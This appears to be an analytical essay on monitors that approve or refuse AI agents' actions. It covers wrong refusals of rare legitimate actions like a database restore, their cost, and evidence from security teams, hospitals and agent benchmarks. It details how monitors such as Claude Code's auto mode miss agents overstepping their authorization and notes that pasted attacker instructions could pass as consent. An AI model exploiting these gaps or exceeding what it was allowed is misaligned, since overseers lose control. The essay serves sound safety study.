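However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. At 0.4%, a task of 200 calls has 0.8 wrong refusals on average, whether they are spread out or bunched together. If they come in runs of four, because one unfamiliar job needs four unfamiliar calls, only about 18% of tasks have any. This is better for most users but worse for the user with the unfamiliar job, whose agent gets stuck repeatedly. In the running example, a restore might need the agent to find the backup, copy it, check it and load it, and all four steps would be new.

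### What security teams find

Security operations centres offer the best available check on this arithmetic, because their staff have dealt with many doubtful alarms for decades. The comparison with a frequency-based monitor is only rough, because most of the centres' alarms come from fixed rules and alarms usually don't block anything.

Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 practitioners, and 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. Two respondents estimated how many alerts turn out to be genuine when someone investigates. One said 1 in 100 and the other said 50 in 200. The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's impression, given in the later interviews. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, and 14 of the 21 worked in Britain.

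The analysts used "false positive" to cover both false alarms, in which nothing relevant happened, and "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A typical benign trigger is an alarm about an outdated version of Java. The version is vulnerable, but the company needs it for an old system and has accepted the risk. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% were mostly benign triggers.

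Some alarms were false. One customer sold furniture, apparently including a fold-down table listed as a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not turn the rule off, because a real attack would match it too.

The distinction matters for judging the tool, but a benign trigger still leads an agent's monitor to refuse wrongly. If the monitor refuses the restore because the agent has never restored a database, it has correctly detected a new action. An analyst can close a correct but pointless alarm and move on, but a refusal leaves the database down.

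In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, recorded between 2018 and 2022. They worked with the center's analysts to classify the 14.4 million alerts from the last part of that period.

| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts, December 2020 to July 2022 |
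|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

About 1 in 13,000 of these alerts was right if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% were right if failed attempts count too. The first figure overstates their precision, because the 1,114 alerts in the top row came from only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them.

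For an agent's monitor, failed attempts should count, since refusing an unauthorized action is right even if the action would have failed. But the higher figure probably overstates the share of correct refusals for a monitor like the one in the example. The Illinois centre keeps parts of its network open to researchers around the world, and strangers scan it constantly. Few people can attack a company's internal operations agent, so the base rate of attacks on it should be much lower.

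The centre also let software act on some alerts without human approval, which is closer to what an agent's monitor does. A router automatically blocked the addresses behind 45% of all alerts, using rules that the staff had deliberately limited to clear signs of attack. Yang and colleagues' percentages imply that about 39% of those alerts were benign triggers, meaning that legitimate activity had set them off. Some of that activity may have been scans by security firms that the centre had hired, and blocking those does little damage.

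Even the staff had trouble telling which activity was legitimate. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking and had never documented.

Despite their number, the alerts missed some attacks. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, 4 set off no relevant alert. In several of these, the attacker logged in with a real user's account and did little that looked unusual on the network. A hijacked agent that sticks to familiar calls would be similarly hard to catch.

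### Would a better detector help?

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that the problem goes deeper than badly tuned detectors. Machine learning had succeeded in many fields, but few organizations used it to find intrusions. Part of the reason, they wrote, was that learning algorithms are much better at recognizing things that resemble past examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually learns from normal activity alone, and its designers treat whatever doesn't fit as an attack. That works only if the training data covers everything legitimate, which it never does on real networks.

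Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between reporting that something is unusual and concluding that it is malicious. Drawing that conclusion requires knowing what the organization permits, which isn't in the network traffic. They also stressed that a wrong book recommendation does an online shop almost no harm, whereas in intrusion detection each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and each missed attack can do serious damage.

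If Sommer and Paxson are right, better statistics can't fix the wrong refusals. Even if the operations agent's monitor had the exact long-run frequency of every type of call, the restore would still be rare and the monitor would still refuse it. They still thought anomaly detection could work, and they advised researchers to give a detector a narrow task and to understand exactly what it detects.

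One response is to remove the causes of alarms instead of handling each alarm. Julisch, in *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency* (2001), grouped similar alarms to help operators find and remove each group's root cause. Removing a few causes may prevent many false alarms. In the Illinois data, three causes account for about 94% of the benign triggers that Yang and colleagues identified: tests by hired security firms, failures in the logging system, and websites with outside names that the centre hosted on its own machines.

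*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing detection rules, is less favorable toward sorting alarms after they go off. Citing earlier work, it describes machine-learning tools that do this as "end of pipe" solutions and identifies overly unspecific rules as a major source of unnecessary work. The equivalent of fixing those rules would be to fix how an agent's monitor describes calls. If half of the 24 daily refusals happen because the monitor treats every new server as a new target, the company can configure it to record the kind of server instead.

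Both remedies work best on recurring causes. One update to the baseline eliminates the 40 daily refusals from a new tool. The first restore is the only case of its kind, and there is nothing to fix until the monitor has refused it.

Another response is to combine several weak signals, so that no single oddity is enough. *Finding Harmony in the Noise* (Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at ING, a bank with more than 50,000 employees. The system groups alerts from four separate security systems by employee and day, and a trained model identifies which groups are attacks. In one test month, the four systems produced about 1,600 alerts a day. In regular use, the combined system typically passes on two or three a day.

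In the published results, the model detected all 592 attacks and raised only two false alarms, but nearly all of those attacks were artificial. The researchers had 12 real examples, from exercises in which the bank's own staff played attackers, and used software to generate thousands of similar ones. They split all the examples at random into training and validation sets, so the model was tested on attacks that closely resembled those it had learned from. On later data without artificial examples, it detected two of four attack days, all four from one exercise on one computer. It missed the first two days, when the testers were only looking around quietly. That is a respectable result, but four days are too few to establish a detection rate.

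Their simpler scoring system shows how sensitive such thresholds can be. It gave each employee points for the day's alerts and flagged anyone who scored at least 8.5. That threshold produced five false alarms on the validation data, and lowering it to 8.0 produced hundreds.

Some evidence suggests that rarity is useful as one signal among several. Yang and colleagues scored each computer in the Illinois centre by how rare its combination of alerts was on a given day. All three attacks they could test stood out clearly from most other activity. Three attacks are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but the result suggests that rarity may be better for deciding what to look at first than what to block.

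Combining independent signals can reduce wrong refusals. Suppose the operations agent's monitor had two independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1.2% and each catching 80% of harmful calls, and refused only calls that failed both. Wrong refusals would fall from 24 a day to about 0.3, and the share of refused calls that were harmful would rise from 0.66% to about 31%. However, the monitor would catch 64% of harmful calls instead of 80%.

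The assumption that the tests are independent fails for legitimate but rare actions. Separate tests for unusual tools, storage sites, data volumes and hours could all flag a restore for the same reason. To tell a restore from an attack, the monitor needs a different kind of signal, such as a record that the customer database has stopped responding.

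## What does a wrong refusal cost?

Most of the operations agent's 24 wrong refusals a day do little harm. If the monitor refuses a certificate check, for example, the agent can find the expiry date another way or leave the check until tomorrow. Refusing the restore does far more harm because the company stays offline.

A wrong refusal can make the agent fail at its task, or succeed more slowly or at a higher computing cost. Worst of all, it may harm someone by delaying a necessary action. Studies of AI agents have measured failure, time and money, but the best evidence on harm from delay comes from hospitals.

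### Coding agents under fixed restrictions

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary security restrictions hinder coding agents. Its tool, Boundary-Bench, adds enforced restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The study tested 12 pairings of a model with the software that runs it, such as GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex. Each pairing attempted each task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

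At the most permissive level, the agent had full administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. The middle level removed the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the agent to about 205 approved internet domains and made most of the file system read-only. Davidovich and colleagues based that level on security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency.

These restrictions were fixed rather than based on frequency scores. The agents had nobody to ask for an exception, and because they weren't told about the restrictions, they saw only an ordinary system error when blocked. A company with such a policy might also consider many of the refusals correct. But the tasks were legitimate and the blocked steps were often mundane, such as installing a package, so the results are a reasonable guide to what happens when an agent can't do a task the usual way.

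Under the strictest policy, all 12 pairings succeeded less often and cost more. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points (from 73.4% to 55.1%), while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%, so success rates alone understate the policy's effect on it. Small differences between pairings mean little with three attempts per task, but the differences between these two are large.

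Most of the lost success came from removing administrator rights. Averaged over the 12 pairings, the success rate fell from 73.7% without restrictions to 61.4% at the middle level, which removed those rights, and to 59.4% at the strictest level, which added network and file limits.

Roughly five to seven points of each pairing's loss were unavoidable because the agent had no permitted way to complete seven of the tasks. Six explicitly require it to install or configure something in a protected directory, and the seventh needs a file available only from a blocked site.

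Davidovich and colleagues found a permitted solution for each of the other 82 tasks, so these remained solvable. On these tasks the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs, and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Early stops barely rose, from 2.4% to 2.7%. So the agents seldom gave up when blocked. They kept working until time ran out, or finished with something that failed the test. In an outage this could be worse than giving up, because an agent that stops early lets a person take over.

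The losses were also concentrated in 32 of the 82 tasks, where the benchmark's own solution failed under the strictest policy and the researchers had to write a different one. The benchmark's solution still worked on the other 50.

| | Usual solution still worked (50 tasks) | Another route needed (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Success without restrictions | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Success under the strictest policy | 71.8% | 54.5% |
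| Cost compared with no restrictions | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |

The two groups were about equally hard before the restrictions, so the policy probably caused the difference. The overall loss of 7.4 points describes neither group well.

To find out what the extra money paid for, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 runs. When the task was to build CompCert, a C compiler, the agent succeeded 84% of the time, about as often as without restrictions, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high. On the other task, training an image classifier with the software package Caffe, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Building another permitted route, for example by compiling tools from source or finding substitute data, accounted for 97% of the added cost. Failed runs cost about as much as successful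 ones. These results come from only one pairing on two tasks.

Agents spent some of the effort repeating blocked actions. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked connections, and an estimated 62% of all blocked connections went to a destination that the same run had already found blocked. Some of these repeats were automatic, because package installers retry by default. Agents didn't retry after errors that looked final, such as a message that the disk was read-only. A monitor might therefore save some of this effort by stating clearly that it has refused the action and that trying again won't help.

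An alternative route can also produce a result that nobody else can use. In one task, agents had to install statistical software and use it to estimate some quantities. Under the strictest policy, the estimates were right in 34 of 36 runs, but every run failed because each agent had put the software in a private directory where a newly started program could not find it. The operations agent could make the same mistake by restoring the customer database to a folder it is allowed to write to, while the company's website still reads from the old location.

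### The price of checking each action

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of a different arrangement, in which a model checks each action and sends rejected ones back for revision. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. After a rejection, the agent read the checker's criticism and tried again, up to three times. If the checker rejected the third attempt, the system let it through anyway so the conversation could continue.

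Agents with a planner and a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as agents without them. Their success rates barely changed. GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two models, succeeded on 21.2% of shop tasks without the checker and 21.5% with a checker that had the shop's rules.

Most of this overhead comes from checking itself, not from wrong refusals. The system has to generate a plan and a check at every step, even if the checker approves everything. Most rejections were also correct, because the agents often broke real rules. The checkers made some mistakes, such as confusing tools that verify a customer's identity, which are always allowed, with tools that change an order. A frequency-based monitor that only looks up a count would need far less computation.

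A single refusal may have done little damage in Sah and colleagues' experiments. Across both models, 21.3% of runs with neither rejections nor errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with rejections alone. Sah and colleagues emphasize how rarely agents recovered after a rejection. In their summary, GPT-OSS-20B recovered about 21% of the time at best, and recovery was close to zero in the hardest cases. But they count any successful run with at least one rejection or error as a recovery, and these small models seldom succeeded even without either.

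Runs with both rejections and ordinary technical errors did much worse, at 7.7%. Harder tasks probably cause more of both, so the refusals may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent in an outage is likely to face both failing systems and an unfamiliar set of actions at once. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of the study's main finding as very low because nobody has replicated it. Both models are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

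### A prescribing alert that delayed treatment

The closest experiment on people is a randomized trial that the epidemiologist Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, but some need both anyway. About 300 a year received them, according to Penn Medicine, which ran the two Philadelphia hospitals in the trial.

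The hospitals' ordering system already produced so many warnings that doctors tended to ignore them. Strom and colleagues randomly assigned half of the 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners to a "nearly hard stop" for this pair of drugs. The system blocked the order unless the clinician justified it by a deliberately inconvenient method. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a report on the trial, the clinician could either enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or telephone the pharmacist. For the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about such orders.

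The alert was very effective. Blocked clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

But four patients in the alert group waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board ended the trial early, after about six months.

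Accounts differ on whether anyone was harmed. Penn Medicine states that none of the four patients was harmed, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The safest reading is that the delays were dangerous but caused no known lasting injury.

Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5%. If clinicians in the alert group would otherwise have behaved like the control group, the block stopped about 85 extra orders, or about 21 for each known treatment delay. Whether that was worth it depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented, which reorder counts don't measure.

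The trial also counted any order that the clinician did not repeat within ten minutes as a desired response, even if the patient urgently needed the drug. A company could easily make the same mistake if it judged its monitor by how many refused calls the agent abandons. It would then count a wrong refusal as a success whenever the agent gave up.

The hospitals learned of the delays because the ethics board had allowed the trial only with monitoring for harm to patients. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the alert so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

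The trial resembles the restore in that the rule was sound, the drug combination was usually a mistake, and there was a route for exceptions, yet delays still happened. The ordering system listed only one medical reason for an exception, so a doctor with any other good reason had to phone. The trial differs in that the block came from a fixed rule about two drugs, and the clinicians, unlike most agents, could tell how sick the patient was.

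### Other studies of hard stops

Prescribing alerts in general seem to help. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Improvement was less consistent in randomized trials (8 of 13) than in other designs (50 of 56), and most of the studies fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria. Only about ten measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Bell and colleagues single out the Philadelphia trial for its unintended delays.

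TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale University review of hard stops, which block an action entirely or until someone else overrides the block. Four of the 32 articles reviewed compared hard stops with softer alerts that a clinician can dismiss by giving a reason, and three of the four found that hard stops worked better. But none compared how often patients suffered adverse events under the two kinds of alert, so the review could not establish whether using hard stops instead of softer alerts was worth the risks.

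Hard stops also caused problems that don't show up in a count of blocked orders. In one study, clinicians avoided a template for chemotherapy notes because it contained a hard stop. In another, doctors rushed through a compulsory pain assessment and left inaccurate records. Of ten studies that covered users' experience, three found poor acceptance. One study with better acceptance attributed it to how rarely the hard stops appeared. That rarity is hard to achieve with a monitor that refuses 24 legitimate calls a day.

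*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that alert systems reduce medication errors. It also found that the net benefit was difficult to estimate because most studies measured either the benefits or the harms, in different settings. Research on agents has the same gap. Boundary-Bench measures the harm restrictions cause but not how much harm they prevent.

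### Why the average cost is misleading

Many rare actions are needed mainly in emergencies, so a frequency-based monitor refuses more legitimate actions during an emergency than on an ordinary day. These refusals also do more harm, because people are waiting for the result.

No one seems to have directly measured how strongly rare actions cluster in emergencies. The nearest evidence again comes from medicine. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, an interview study about a life-threatening reaction to infection, reports that clinicians complained of hard-stop alerts that held up their work. It also cites earlier research linking such interruptions to antibiotics being given later. This evidence is about interruptions in general, not refusals of unusual treatments, so the case for clustering rests mainly on the argument that emergencies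 are themselves rare.

The effect on the operations agent's monitor could be large. Suppose the company has one outage in two years, and the agent makes 150 calls during it. Most steps of a recovery are new to the monitor, and it refuses 40 of the calls. Each refusal delays the recovery by 12 minutes, which costs $10,000 if the outage costs $50,000 an hour. On ordinary days, a wrong refusal costs $5 in extra computing and attention.

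| | Ordinary days | During the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate calls in two years | about 1,460,000 | 150 |
| Wrong refusals | about 17,500 | 40 |
| Cost of each | $5 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $87,500 | $400,000 |

The outage accounts for about 0.2% of the wrong refusals and 82% of their cost. Wrong refusals cost about $28 on average, but none in the example costs close to that.

It is tempting to estimate the total by multiplying the average refusal rate by the average cost of a refused call. This gives the wrong answer whenever the two rise together. For a randomly chosen legitimate call, let R be 1 if the monitor refuses it and 0 if not, and let C be what refusing it would cost. The expected cost per call is

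E[R × C] = E[R] × E[C] + Cov(R, C),

where E means the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if refusals are more common among calls that are expensive to refuse. In the example, the average refusal rate is 1.2% and the average cost of refusing a call would be about $6, which multiply to 7 cents per call. The true figure is 33 cents. The missing 26 cents is the covariance, and nearly all of it comes from 40 calls.

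A trial period probably wouldn't reveal this. If outages come once every two years on average, a one-month trial has about a 4% chance of including one. In the other 96% of cases, the company would conclude that a wrong refusal costs $5. A benchmark made of typical tasks has the same weakness.

### When a permitted alternative exists

Defenders of strict monitors can reply that a wrong refusal usually does little harm because the agent can do something else. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, argues that occasionally refusing a valid action is "recoverable", while the check prevents irreversible mistakes. On this view, a few thousand wrong refusals that cost $5 each are worth accepting to prevent the deletion of one database.

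This is a good argument for most of the refusals in the example. It also fits the paper's checks, which test a proposed action against the local environment, such as the current file and the installed tools. An agent that learns a tool is missing can install it or use another. But when the monitor refuses a correct call because it is rare, the agent has nothing to fix.

Whether an agent can recover from a refusal also depends on the software around it. During the Boundary-Bench experiments, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety filters interrupted 98 runs of legitimate tasks. OpenAI's Codex automatically retries an interrupted request, and 25 of its 43 interrupted runs continued to the end, of which 23 passed. Anthropic's route had no retry after a final refusal, so all 55 of its interrupted runs ended there. Retrying worked for OpenAI because its filter did not always flag the same task. It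 would not help with a frequency-based monitor whose baseline is unchanged, because that monitor would refuse an identical restore every time.

A wrong refusal can do harm even when a permitted alternative exists. All 32 tasks in the right-hand column of the Boundary-Bench table had a permitted solution, but the agents had to find it themselves within a time limit. Their success rate on these tasks fell by 15.8 points and their costs more than doubled. An operations agent may take a day too long to find a permitted way to rebuild the database from old order files.

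A wrong refusal does little harm when there is an alternative, the agent can find it, and the delay does little damage. There is no alternative if the offsite backup is the only remaining copy of the customer data. An agent might also find an alternative that its principal has not permitted, which saves time but defeats the monitor's purpose.

A company can check in advance where wrong refusals are likely to do harm. Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy, a test that requires no AI agent. The usual solutions broke on 32 tasks that were still solvable, and those tasks later accounted for 83.5% of the extra failures on the solvable tasks. The company could do the same with its written recovery procedures, testing them against the monitor on a quiet day with a spare copy of the database and noting each step the monitor refuses. If a refused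 step has no quick alternative, the company needs someone who can authorize it at any hour during an outage.

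## Can a monitor judge authorization instead of rarity?

A monitor can have a second AI model judge whether the principal's request covers an action, instead of counting how often the agent has taken it. If an engineer types "the customer database is gone, restore it from last night's backup", the restore is plainly authorized even though the operations agent has never done one. The push of private code to a public repository fails the same test, however common the command is.

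Judging authorization helps most when the principal has mentioned the action. An unattended operations agent may have only a general instruction, such as "keep the shop online." The reviewing model then has little basis for deciding whether that instruction covers overwriting the production database.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented and widely used monitor of this kind. It became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward.

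Most actions never reach the reviewing model. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do commands the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. The reviewing model checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and work the agent delegates to other agents.

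The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. The action runs unless the model flags it, in which case the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Because only the final instruction differs, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

The model checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. The rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent did not create. A restore that overwrites a production database would probably match at least one rule, so whether the model approves it would depend on what the user said.

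Anthropic tells the model to read the user's words narrowly. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Delegated tasks need a separate check because they look like user requests to the agent that receives them. Auto mode therefore reviews a task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still clear that no person asked for it.

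### The error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewing model on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Real calls wrongly refused | Overstepping actions let through | Artificial leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

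In 10,000 calls, the first stage alone would wrongly refuse about 850. The second stage cuts that to about 40, but it also releases about one in nine of the overstepping actions that the first stage correctly flagged. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The 0.4% is an average over ordinary work by people at the company that makes the tool. It doesn't measure how often auto mode refuses rare but legitimate actions, and a handful of wrongly refused restores would barely change it.

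Newer figures mostly concern misses. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to judge than overreach by an agent trying to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewing model in response, and the model's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

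Anthropic gave no new rate of wrong refusals. It reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a refusal, and called this evidence that the feature is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But most of those refusals could be wrong. At the earlier rate of 0.4% wrong refusals per call, a session of 26 calls would have about a 10% chance of including one even if the agent never did anything harmful.

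### Danger is easier to recognize than consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly identified the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The user did ask for a cleanup, but never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier and the model treated that as approval for the next. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the model's instructions, but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

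The restore raises the same difficulty, because "Keep the shop online" doesn't mention a restore either. If the model reads general requests strictly, it will refuse the restore, but if it reads them generously, it will also let the agent overwrite shared history. To avoid relying on the model's reading, a company can write the permission down in advance, for instance as an exception that allows a restore when the database has stopped responding. But then someone has to think of the case beforehand, which is the weakness of fixed rules.

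What the user says makes a large difference. Anthropic tried a version of the reviewing model that received only the agent's tool calls. It missed the fewest overstepping actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly requested. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agents' defences leave open, found the same effect by accident. To get auto mode's verdict on particular calls, the researchers put each call in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent would propose it. Auto mode allowed some calls and denied others. When they put the same instruction in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every call they presented.

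That helps the engineer who explicitly asks for a restore. It also suggests that a user could accidentally authorize an action by pasting in an outside email that contains an attacker's instructions.

### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose scope was deliberately unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also has similarly named jobs the request doesn't cover. For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which targets the user had authorized.

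The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorized ones, partly because file edits skip review. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits, and auto mode let through all 51 unauthorized edits. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited the records directly. A real computing cluster would not usually store its records in the project folder, but some companies keep their server settings in ordinary project files.

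The other 160 actions did reach the reviewing model, and it did little better on them. It refused 27 of 91 unauthorized actions (30%) and 22 of 69 authorized ones (32%), so it was no more likely to refuse an unauthorized action than an authorized one.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the model was reacting to how much a command would affect, not to whether the user had authorized its target. It rarely flagged commands that deleted one precisely named branch belonging to someone else, but it scrutinized commands that deleted several at once. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when a request concerned a single named target, compared with 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain part of that gap. The model was also stricter about both authorized and unauthorized actions when the stakes were higher. It refused 9.2% of authorized actions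 on low-impact systems and 34.8% on high-impact ones, such as production services.

These results are discouraging for the restore, which is a broad action on a high-impact system. Ji and colleagues stress that the results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. They ran each request once, in early 2026, with an older model, and another AI model judged the actions (a person agreed with it on 44 of 50). Some refusals were repeats, because the agent retried blocked restarts one at a time. The exact percentages are probably out of date, but a model that reads only the request and the command still often can't tell whose job it is about to let the agent cancel.

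### What the reviewing model isn't shown

Auto mode withholds that information on purpose. The reviewing model doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the results of the agent's tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic accepts that the reviewing model therefore can't tell whether the agent found a particular job in a list or made it up if the user never named it. In the restore example, the error messages that prove the database is gone are tool results, so the reviewing model would see the command to overwrite the database but not those messages.

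*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a monitor that works with even less information. Fixed rules and a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) check each action first. A larger language model then judges doubtful cases from the action's type and contents alone, without the user's request or any history. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, and Fokou tested it by feeding 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones directly to the monitor.

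In its strictest setting, Parallax blocked all 280 harmful actions but also refused 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. The small classifier caused 14 of those refusals. Its developers had trained it to recognize prompt injection in text, not to judge agents' actions, and it labelled ordinary file writes and emails as attacks with complete confidence. The larger model caused the other four, on commands it couldn't interpret without context. Fokou notes that those four might not recur, because the model's answers vary between runs.

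In the default setting, seven types of action skip the small classifier and go straight to the larger model. Parallax then refused none of the 50 legitimate actions and missed three of the 280 harmful ones. This small change brought a large improvement, but Fokou had revised the rules after earlier tests revealed gaps, and the legitimate actions were everyday ones like installing packages. With only 50 of them, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 7%. The result shows that the wrong kind of training can cause many wrong refusals, but not that Parallax would allow a restore.

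Fokou describes withholding context as a deliberate tradeoff that makes the larger model harder to manipulate but sometimes leads it to misjudge actions it lacks the context to understand. Showing the model more text doesn't always help. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewing model got worse at catching actions that exceeded the agent's authorization, possibly because the agent's account of events influenced its judgment.

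Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more helpful result in *Shall We Approve?*. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They varied what a reviewing model could read.

| What the reviewing model reads | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins wrongly refused |
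|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the model's own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed-off copy of the agent's workspace and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. The reviewing model then reads a short report of these effects. If it approves the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewing model blocked the command.

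More dialogue made the model more suspicious of dangerous and harmless commands alike, whereas a record of what had happened let it distinguish them. Auto mode, which has no such record, refused only 3.9% of the safe twins in the same study, but 62.7% of its dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no monitor at all. (The researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so Anthropic's own model might do better.)

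These tasks suit Caper particularly well because no user wanted the hidden deletion. Given only the command and its observed effects, without the request, the reviewing model did not wrongly refuse any twins. A restore is harder because it deliberately destroys a database's current contents. It also reaches outside the workspace, to an offsite store and a production server, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't undo effects there. A company could have the agent restore the backup to a spare server first and let the monitor inspect the copy, but that takes time during an outage.

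The monitor can also look up the relevant facts itself, as auto mode now does in some cases. The reviewing model receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's visibility (public or private) before a code push. Anthropic attributes the improvement on Apollo's attacks mainly to such additions. Anthropic's configuration guide also explains how administrators can list in advance the repositories, storage sites and domains their organization trusts, so that auto mode stops blocking routine work with them.

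The operations agent's monitor could do the same for the restore. The company would list the offsite backup as trusted, and the monitor would query the customer database directly before deciding. If the database didn't respond, the monitor would have evidence of an outage from a source other than the agent. An attacker who had caused the outage could still try to make the agent load a tampered backup, so the monitor would also have to check which backup the agent had chosen.

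Even so, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a restore is one.

### Using rarity to choose what to review

A monitor that judges authorization can still use rarity to decide which actions deserve a careful look. The first stage of auto mode wrongly flags 8.5% of calls, which would be too many if each flag were a refusal but is acceptable because a flag only leads to a closer look in the second stage. The operations agent's monitor flags 1.2% of legitimate calls for being new, so it would be a far more selective trigger for that closer look.

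Suppose a reviewing model catches 83% of harmful calls and wrongly refuses 0.4% of legitimate calls overall, as auto mode did in Anthropic's tests. Suppose also that it wrongly refuses 10% of new legitimate calls, which is a guess. If it is equally likely to catch a harmful call whether or not the call is new, the company's options compare as follows.

| Policy | Legitimate calls reviewed per day | Wrong refusals per day | Harmful calls stopped |
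|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every new call | 0 | 24 | 80% |
| Review new calls, allow the rest | 24 | 2.4 | 66% |
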